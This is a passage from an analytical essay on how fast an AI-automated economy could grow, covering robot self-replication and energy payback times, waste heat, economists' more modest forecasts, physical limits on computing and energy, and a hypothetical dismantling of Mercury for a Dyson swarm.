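Old methods might allow faster growth than modern ones. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that the US economy's maximum growth rate if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. Companies kept buying equipment to save on workers, so each unit of output came to require more capital. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were nearly free. An automated company could also do without offices and build equipment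 to last a few years instead of thirty. Combining such changes brings the doubling time down to between four and eight months. The savings on offices are the most certain of these gains, while those from flimsier equipment depend on engineering that nobody has worked out in detail.

### The first doubling would be the slowest

All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy is far from it. It makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any general-purpose robots. Binder modelled the transition with 71 sectors and found that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Electricity is a useful measure because every industry needs it. Machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity grows more slowly because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations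 need a lot of capital.

Living standards do not fall in this model, because each sector must keep supplying consumers with at least as much as it does now. The prices of physical goods would still rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction work. Factories might employ more people for a while. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

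The model assumes that a single planner directs all investment, which probably makes the transition faster than a real one would be. But it also starts from today's economy, which could make the transition too slow, because companies may have automated much more by the time AI can do every job. The four years are counted from when full automation becomes possible, not from a calendar date.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

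Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached similar doubling times by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving advice. Then robots do all the physical work, including building more robots. Finally, nanotechnology allows microscopic machines to assemble products from very small parts.

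The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, and a summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this might take only a few years. Davidson and Hadshar get the factor of ten by multiplying three rough guesses: workers become twice as productive, companies are run three times as well, and office workers moving to manual jobs double the manual workforce. The threefold gain for companies is probably too high. Binder cites research suggesting that only about a third of the gap between average and leading plants comes from things like management and training, which AI could improve, while the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error. Producing ten times as much would also take far more materials and energy, and giving workers better instructions would only partly reduce that need.

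For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how quickly robots could copy themselves. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so at that rate capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker, so it does $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, which will go on making robots for years. If the number of robots doubles every few months, most of the factories have to be new, and the price of each robot has to cover much more of that cost. After adjusting for this, they again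 get about a year, although one of their appendices ends with "a few years".

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it appears. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of their two methods, and both teams compare the value of physical capital with the value of what it produces. A mistake in that approach, such as treating a dollar of today's factory output as a dollar of self-copying machinery, would affect both teams' estimates. Binder's figures deserve more weight because he traces each industry's suppliers instead of treating manufacturing as a whole.

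### Speeding up through experience

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. In this pattern, called an experience curve, a product's cost tends to fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Across the industries they reviewed, costs halved after 1 to 10 doublings of production, except for computer chips, where costs halved after only about a fifth of a doubling. They expect the cost of robots to halve after 1 to 5 doublings.

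If robots take half as much work to make, they can copy themselves twice as fast. Suppose experience halves the work per robot after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The number of robots grows a thousandfold in about 5.4 years, compared with 10 years without any learning. Infinitely many doublings would take six years in total, so this is another model that reaches infinity at a finite date, and it has to fail before then.

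Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that use as much energy as a human body, there could be 100 trillion robots, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. Under their middle assumption about the effect of experience, the doubling time would fall to a few hours before robots reached that number. Under a cautious assumption it would fall to a few days, and under an aggressive one to less than a second. No factory could turn ore into robots in less than a second, so at least the aggressive version of the curve must break down long before then.

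The billionfold increase looks large because humanoid robots are rare today. The mines, steelworks and power stations that robots depend on are already very large industries. World energy use is about 18 trillion watts and could grow only about 550-fold, or nine doublings, before it took up the same 5 percent of sunlight. If costs halved after every three doublings, industry as a whole would grow eight times as fast, and a doubling time of one year would shrink to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that some other type of equipment with a less favourable curve could hold robots back.

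Experience curves also may not apply to growth this fast. In most past data, production rose over decades in which engineers were also doing research, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from making more units and how much from time spent on research. AI might do the research faster, but testing the new designs in factories would still take time.

### A power system that pays back its energy in ten days

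Binder considered how energy limits the speed of growth. A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than 10% a day, however fast its factories are, because it would not have the energy to build panels any faster.

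Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of their material helps them survive 25 years outdoors, which is unnecessary in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panels weigh about 100 grams per square metre and consist of a plastic film with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Robots would unroll the film and staple it to the ground. Batteries made from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

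Building the whole system takes about 900,000 joules for each watt it delivers on average. One watt is one joule per second, so the system generates as much energy as it took to build in 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. If this were the only limit, the system could double in about a week. The energy needed to build smelters, chip plants and other factories raises the minimum doubling time to 13 days, and delays in processing materials and building the factories raise it to 16. If every link in the supply chain added up to twelve days of transport and waiting, the doubling time could approach a month.

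Parts of the design are unproven. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale. The battery's main catalyst must work for a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The design could use a simpler catalyst instead, with some loss of efficiency. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of world power supply, unless engineers extract iodine from seawater and find a substitute for caesium.

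The factories in the calculation are also hypothetical. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate the lightest plant that could carry out each of 36 processes. The improvements for aluminium and copper smelters are large but not absurd. An aluminium smelter would take 16 days to handle as much energy as was used to build it, compared with 38 days for the industry today, and a copper smelter would take 21 days instead of 72.

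The calculation puts a limit on how fast the power system can copy itself, but the rest of the economy may not keep up. In a version of Binder's model with round-the-clock plants and no facilities for human staff, making energy free shortens the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics.

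Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose that machines could replace themselves in a year, as in the toy economy, but that each new machine has to wait a time τ before it starts work. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows for a similar one-sector economy, the growth rate then has to satisfy

*g* = *a*e^(−*g*τ)

where *a* is the growth rate without delays. If *a* is 1 and the delay is a year, *g* is 0.57. Making the machines ten times as productive raises *g* only to 1.75, about three times as much. To double in weeks, an industry has to deliver and install its equipment in days.

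### Small machines, flies and rats

Smaller machines can often work faster. A commenter on Binder's series, who describes himself as an engineer, had earlier estimated that a normal-sized machine shop able to copy itself would double in about a year. With everything a fifth the size, round-the-clock work and cheaper equipment, his estimate fell to about five weeks. He assumed that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, but noted exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. The small factories could later build full-sized ones. The estimate is rough, and nobody has built such a shop.

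Living things are the best evidence that very fast copying is possible. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought consider them too simple to compare with an industry. They prefer a comparison with animals that have brains and can respond to what they sense. Under good conditions, fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks are a reasonable upper limit on how fast robots could double.

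The comparison leaves out much of the work an industry must do. Flies and rats eat food that plants have made, and they do not mine ore, refine metal or build their own power supply. Some algae come closer, since they live on sunlight and simple chemicals and can double in a couple of hours, but they do not make electricity, send energy over long distances or build large solid structures.

Biology does not set a firm limit in the other direction either, because animals evolved to survive and reproduce in the wild, and none of them were made of steel or silicon. Machines might copy themselves faster than flies do, or never come close to the speed of rats. Physical limits, such as the energy needed to make a material, apply to both animals and machines.

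Nanotechnology would remove some of the delays but not all of these limits. Microscopic machines could absorb material quickly and would not have to wait for large factories. But a nanotechnological economy that stores power overnight and sends it across a continent would still need batteries and power lines. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy any battery can hold, and conductors have to be thick enough to carry the current. Binder thinks such an economy would still take weeks to double. If the machines could do everything where the sunlight falls, the thickness of the solar panels would be the main constraint, and energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days. His calculation does not address whether anyone can build general-purpose machines of this kind.

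### Objections to the calculation

Most criticism concerns the starting assumption that machines can do everything. Binder argues that AI that can do every remote job could also control robots, because such jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. People have long used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction, so the hardware can do skilled work when it is controlled well. This makes full automation plausible once AI is capable enough, but factories, mines and building sites need many kinds of physical work that these two examples don't cover.

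People might still have to do a few tasks for a long time. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could take these over. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects machines to be able to do the remaining tasks by then. The argument works well if most people can do those tasks, but less well if they need rare skills, because a company can't turn a million former drivers into experts on chip-making equipment in four years.

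Chips may be a bottleneck even with full automation. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter found it "super plausible" that advanced chip production could not double every year, because it is so complex and takes so long to expand. Binder answered that chips account for a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that producers can start expanding earlier to make up for long waits. But he admitted that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his data. Because the data are averages over whole sectors, they can't settle whether chip production would be one.

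Another reader asked who would buy "a car every other day". Much of the output would be more factories, not consumer goods. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would keep demand growing for three or four doublings. After that, growth would continue only if the people or AI systems in charge wanted it for some other purpose, such as an arms race or a very large construction project.

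Physical output could also grow much faster than gross domestic product (GDP). Goods that machines make almost free might shrink to a small share of spending, as farm products did, while services such as live performances and childcare dominate GDP and hold down its growth, an effect economists call cost disease. Binder replies that he is forecasting steel, power and machines, which matter more than GDP for military strength or material comfort. But the difference between physical output and GDP explains only part of the gap between his forecast and those of economists. If goods that make up 5 percent of spending double in a year, they alone add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth. In an industrial explosion, a large share of spending would also go to new machines, which GDP includes.

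Governments could forbid or limit automated factories. Binder doubts that such restrictions would last, because any state or country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. He may be right about the incentives, but this argument is not based on the input-output tables. A country would also need chips, robots and advanced AI to benefit from its neighbours' restrictions, and the few countries that make them could refuse to sell.

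Vasco Grilo, a writer who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood". This is fair. The tables show what an automated economy could do with its equipment, not when AI will be able to run a steelworks or whether anyone will let it. They do answer one objection that would otherwise lower the odds, which is that factories cannot reproduce themselves that fast.

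### Why most economists forecast far less

Economists expect much slower growth even if AI becomes very capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and successful forecasters about the US economy. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 if it happened. At that rate an economy takes 20 years to double. Doubling in 1.2 years, Binder's figure, would require growth of about 80 percent a year.

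The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. Companies took decades to reorganize around electricity and computers. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and some work may continue to depend on people. Several economists also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they do not easily explain slow growth twenty years after machines have learned to do nearly everything. The economists were also unsure of their forecasts. Under the rapid scenario, they gave an 80 percent chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1 and 7 percent. The survey ended in February 2026, before the AI advances later that year.

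Binder suggests that anyone who forecasts slow growth is really predicting that full automation won't happen. The survey results partly support him. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent, so they were imagining an economy that still relied on human workers. But they had been told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that laws, habits and practical difficulties might delay its use. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

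In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most developed argument for slower growth. They argue that weak links, the slow tasks in production, limit output much as slow experiments limit research. In a related essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks, which delays the large gains.

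Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data since 1950. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs, and that most productivity growth came from automating more tasks. In the model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. One weak point is the record of when each task was automated. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic".

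The blog essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to such weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog reply to Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but predicts that automation will come sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

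The models differ less than the forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, and Binder's calculation starts at that point. Before then, the main difference is how quickly automation happens. In Binder's example, people still do one task in twenty, so output can rise 20-fold before labour runs short. If that rise took fifty years, growth would be about 6 percent a year. If machines took over the other nineteen tasks in five years, and factories could be built fast enough, growth would be about 80 percent a year.

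## When would physical limits end the growth?

An economy that grows by 80 percent a year is a million times its original size after 24 years. If energy use grew at the same rate, it would exceed the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 16 years, and would be more than a hundred times that amount after 24. At the growth rates of recent decades, energy use would take almost four centuries to reach the same limit.

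### How many doublings are left?

People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. (Some estimates are closer to 18, which makes little difference here.) The number of doublings left before a limit is log₂(limit/20 terawatts). Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times present energy use, so energy use could double about 12.6 times before it equaled the sunlight Earth absorbs.

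The table combines the Sun's total output with thresholds for Earth from *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018). That paper updates calculations that the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner published in 1975.

| Limit | Terawatts | Doublings from today | Years if each takes 1 year | Years if each takes 30 years |
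|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 1 °C | 2,100 | 6.7 | 7 | 200 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 22,000 | 10.1 | 10 | 300 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 12.6 | 13 | 380 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 173,000 | 13.1 | 13 | 390 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 44.1 | 44 | 1,320 |

Doubling every thirty years means growing by 2.3 percent a year, roughly the historical pace. The physicist Murphy uses this rate in *Limits to economic growth* and gets similar dates. If energy use doubled every month, it would pass the sunlight limit after 13 months and the Sun's output in less than four years, assuming that collectors in space could multiply that fast.

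Better measurements would hardly change these figures. Even if a limit were ten times as high, growth would reach it only 3.3 doublings later.

The economy can grow faster than its energy use if efficiency improves. Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1 percent a year. But electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. Most uses of energy therefore have room for at most a few more doublings of efficiency, though computing has room for far more.

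### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For small changes, the warming from waste heat is therefore about

Δ*T* = (*T*/4) × (*P*/*S*)

where *T* is Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, *P* is the power people use and *S* is the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Today's 20 terawatts cause a warming of about a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse gases in the air. By another measure, in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), waste heat equals 1/36 of the heat that Earth is now accumulating each year.

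Waste heat is negligible now but would not remain so in an industrial explosion. In the *AI 2040* scenario, output grows 32-fold in five years. If energy from nuclear and fossil fuels grew as much, waste heat would reach 1.3 watts per square metre, about half the present effect of greenhouse gases. Mullan and Haqq-Misra treat 12 °C of warming as the most that people could endure across much of the planet. Balbi and Lingam think that 6 °C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and that 42 °C could start to strip the planet of its water. Waste heat would have to double about nine times to cause 6 °C of warming. At 1 percent growth, Balbi and Lingam expect Earth to lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years, counting from around 1800.

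Solar power causes less warming because most of the light would have heated the ground anyway. Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, and dark panels add heat by absorbing some of that light. Even perfectly black panels would add only about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect, so switching to solar power allows nearly two more doublings of energy use. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that such panels would have to cover 40 percent of the planet to cause 12 °C of warming. Panels as reflective as the ground beneath them would cause no extra warming but would collect less energy.

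Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, and including it would shorten that time by about five years.

They estimate that AI's electricity use has been growing by 15 percent a year, but the calculation applies that rate to all energy use. They say AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which appears to be the share for all data centres. Even at that level, AI would have used only about 1/400 of the world's energy. At 15 percent annual growth, AI would take about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does today. The 67-year figure therefore applies if all industry grows as fast as data centres.

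Nachtrieb works at MIT's business school and Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They call solar collectors in space "the obvious next step". This recommendation is close to Blue Origin's business, which is a reason to be cautious about it. Their calculations don't raise the same concern, because they largely agree with Murphy's.

Their paper also shows why plentiful fuel would not solve the problem. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, the deuterium would last about 680 years, and at 15 percent about 150. At either growth rate, the planet would overheat long before the deuterium ran out, so people could never use most of it on Earth.

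Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that heat will become the main bottleneck for AI within decades. That could happen in an industrial explosion, but at ordinary growth rates even 1 °C of warming from waste heat is about two centuries away. The planetary limits in the essay are illustrative rather than measured. Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres into space, which would keep the heat away from Earth. But machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiation, so large data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

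### The Sun's whole output

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He calculated that if energy use grew 1 percent a year, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in 3,200 years. A Dyson swarm of collectors around the Sun could capture much of that output.

The collectors would also radiate heat, some of it towards Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that life on Earth could survive only if the collectors were beyond Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon. Collecting 4 percent of the Sun's power instead of all of it would remove fewer than five of the 44 doublings, so a shortage of materials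 would lower this limit only slightly.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) calls the Sun's output a "luminosity limit" rather than a final limit, because a civilization might get more energy by removing matter from a star and using it faster than the star does. That gain would still be finite. Turning the Sun's entire mass into energy within a year, which no known process could do, would allow only about 44 more doublings.

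A civilization need not approach these limits. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* also discusses ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now, and energy use exceeds the planetary level in only one. These are constructed stories rather than forecasts, but they show that people could spread through the solar system without using anything close to all its energy.

### Why expansion to other stars would be slow growth

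Nothing travels faster than light. After *t* years, a civilization that starts from one place can therefore reach at most a sphere with a radius of *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The volume of the sphere is proportional to *t*³. If stars are evenly spread, the available energy *E* is too, and its percentage growth rate is

(d*E*/d*t*)/*E* = 3*t*²/*t*³ = 3/*t*

Growth can be at most 3 percent a year after a century of expansion, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.03 percent after ten thousand. Each doubling makes the total expansion time 26 percent longer, so a civilization that has been expanding for 1,000 years needs another 260 to double. These limits are generous because they assume that ships travel at the speed of light and that each star is useful on arrival. The galaxy is also a fairly thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, energy grows only with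 *t*², where *t* is the time since expansion began, and the limit on annual growth falls from 3/*t* to 2/*t*.

Colin McInnes, an aerospace engineer, called this barrier the "light cage" in 2002. To keep growing at a constant rate *r*, a civilization would have to expand at the speed of light once its radius reached 3*c*/*r*. At 1 percent a year, that radius is 300 light-years. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), McInnes calculated that a civilization starting with a sphere the size of Earth would reach that radius in 8,000 years. Slower ships would make the limiting radius much smaller but only slightly shorten the time. If ships could travel at only 1 percent of the speed of light, the radius would be three light-years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star.

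*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) reports that McInnes expected either a collapse or a deliberate halt to growth at this point. Neither follows from the geometry, since growth could slow gradually as new stars became harder to reach.

Under the most extreme forecasts, growth would reach the light-speed limit within a short distance. An economy that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69 percent, which light-speed expansion could sustain only out to a radius of 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star. Other stars could therefore contribute almost nothing before expansion became too slow, so physical growth with a doubling time of a year or less would have to end, or slow enormously, within the solar system.

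### How much computing does physics allow?

Energy limits alone don't determine how much AI systems could think, because computers could do far more computation per joule than they do now. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Erasure sets a bit that could be 0 or 1 to 0. This reduces disorder in the computer's memory, so the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase elsewhere to compensate. At room temperature, the minimum heat is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

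A colder computer can erase more bits per joule, but it also loses heat more slowly. At a tenth of the temperature, each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, but a square metre of radiator emits only a ten-thousandth as much heat. The computer would need a thousand times the radiator area to erase bits at the same rate.

Landauer's limit does not apply to steps that a computer can undo. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information. In reversible computing, each gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The computer then has to store its intermediate results or undo them step by step, and it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. Reversible computers could in principle use much less energy per step than Landauer's limit, but engineers have built only small ones.

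Computing speed also has a limit, which would apply even without friction or waste heat. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, counting all the energy in its mass, *mc*². He calculated that it could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. This computer, which Lloyd called the "ultimate laptop", would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so the calculation doesn't show what anyone could build.

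*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (Herrmann-Pillath, 2025) argues that real computers cannot reach Landauer's limit even in theory, and that tightening energy constraints therefore rule out explosive growth from AI. Computers may well be unable to reach the limit, but that would not by itself rule out explosive growth. Today's chips use about three million times the minimum energy, so getting to within a factor of 100 of it would still make them about 30,000 times as efficient.

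### How much room does AI have?

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) combine such limits into an estimate for AI as a whole. They measure progress in effective compute and set aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | AI can learn far more efficiently than people |
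| Better chips | 6 | Chips approach Landauer's limit |
| More power on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and total energy use 3,000-fold |
| Solar power from space | 9 | Collectors capture the Sun's whole output |
| Total | 33 | |

Without power from space, the total is 24 orders of magnitude. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, it would reach that total after 24 years and the total with power from space after 33. But Ord showed that the minimum time for one round of each feedback loop also limits how fast growth can go.

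The chip estimate has the firmest basis. At Landauer's limit, a joule allows 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures per calculation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. That assumption is a rough guess, but a tenfold error would change the result by only one order of magnitude. A larger uncertainty is how close chips can get to the limit, since current chip technology has room for only about two orders of magnitude of improvement.

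The software estimate is much weaker. Davidson and colleagues started from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, about 10²⁴ operations. They assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations, with the jump from GPT-4 matching the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That leaves five orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people. They added between 4 and 12 more for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, a range they took from unpublished work by Davidson. The 13 is the midpoint of the resulting range of 9 to 17. Using the ends of that range changes the overall total to 29 or 37.

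The energy estimate depends partly on how much of the world's electricity people choose to use for AI. Davidson and colleagues think AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent and suppose that this could rise to between 10 and 30 percent, but no physical law sets that share. A 3,000-fold increase in energy use would require about half the sunlight Earth absorbs. In Mullan and Haqq-Misra's model, collecting that much with black panels would warm the planet by about 10 °C.

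Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, so their total is best read as evidence that the known physical limits are very far away. The total also measures computing, and intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing, as Thorstad argues.

### Does finite matter limit knowledge and value?

In *This Can't Go On*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky applies similar arithmetic to the whole economy. After 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent a year, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time. By the same reasoning, the economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

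Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year is a brief phase that will end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. This is a convincing argument against treating present growth as permanent, because the limit is 8,200 years away, which is less time than people have been farming. But we cannot infer from a limit that distant what will happen first. Growth that slowly fades over the next thousand years fits the argument as well as an explosion does. Karnofsky favours an explosion partly because of Roodman's extrapolation, which does not account well for the slowdown in recent decades.

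Some readers objected that creating more value does not have to use more matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, so people could in principle keep getting richer with the same resources. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with a thought experiment in which one second of bliss is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, each person spends a whole year in such bliss, and there are as many of these people as there are atoms in the galaxy. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years and would then have to exceed it. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only about a century.) He admits such growth is "possible in theory" but sees no good reason to expect it.

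Murphy gives an economic argument that value cannot keep growing without growth in physical resources. If half of the economy depends on physical resources whose supply has stopped growing, and the economy still grows tenfold each century, the share that depends on them falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, although everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. He thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that prices would settle at some minimum share of income and that growth would stop.

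Murphy's argument is weaker for goods that people want only in limited amounts. Farming became a tiny part of the US economy without anyone buying up all the food, though farmers could expand production when demand rose. The argument is more convincing for energy and land, since richer people or AI systems could always find uses for more of them.

A more basic limit is that a finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space can store only a finite number of bits, as in Lloyd's calculation. Although there are infinitely many theorems to prove, a civilization could store only finitely many at once. New knowledge may also become too expensive to acquire long before storage runs out. Herrmann-Pillath cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that research brings diminishing returns and needs ever more equipment.

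The same reasoning limits value, at least when measured by a fixed standard. If matter can take only finitely many distinguishable arrangements, one of them must be the best or tied for best. But no physical law determines how much better than the present that arrangement would be, so nobody can calculate this limit, unlike the limit on energy.

These limits rule out infinite progress, and they rule out a century of yearly doublings in energy use even if people could burn up the Sun. They still leave room for a lot of growth. In Roodman's data, world output grew about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, or between 15 and 16 doublings. Energy use could double about ten more times before waste heat made much of Earth unlivable, and 44 times before it reached the Sun's whole output.

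## Could expansion to other stars follow quickly?

Expansion to other stars would add energy and material only slowly, but a civilization might still be able to set out soon after a singularity. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the most detailed case for a fast start in *Eternity in six hours*. They analyzed a plan to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy humanity can still reach, and concluded that people could begin it within decades if certain technologies existed. Nobody has built most of these technologies, and one step would melt the equipment unless engineers changed the design.

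Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what people could build, without forecasting that they will. They assume people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and machines will be able to do any task, so they consider AI and self-copying machines plausible within the next few millennia. The project would take "decades" once such machines exist, but the paper doesn't give a calendar date.

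### Taking Mercury apart

The project starts with a Dyson swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Mercury would supply the material, since it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. If half its mass became collectors at Mercury's distance, they could surround the Sun with a layer as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface would power the first machines, which would mine rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Other machines would turn the rock into solar collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that each load takes five years to become a working collector. Under these assumptions, the machines would use up Mercury in 31 years and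 remove most of its mass in the last four.

The five-year wait for processing limits how fast this loop can grow. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, and a square metre of collector requires nearly 8 kilograms of rock. Under these assumptions, each collector would supply enough energy to lift the material for another in less than three days. Binder's formula for growth with a delay then gives a doubling time of a little over eight months. If processing took one year instead of five, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks and the whole job would take roughly ten years.

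Heat is a more serious problem than energy. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that a large share of the Sun's output would go to Mercury near the end of the project. If the Sun's entire output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. Rock melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant material melts at around 4,000.

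The table shows how long the work would take if the machines had to keep the surface below a given temperature, with half the power lifting material and half becoming heat. This split is more favourable than Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption.

| Surface temperature | Time to remove all of Mercury | Time to remove 1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kelvin | 13,000 years | 220 years |
| 2,000 kelvin | 840 years | 14 years |
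| 4,000 kelvin | 53 years | 10 months |

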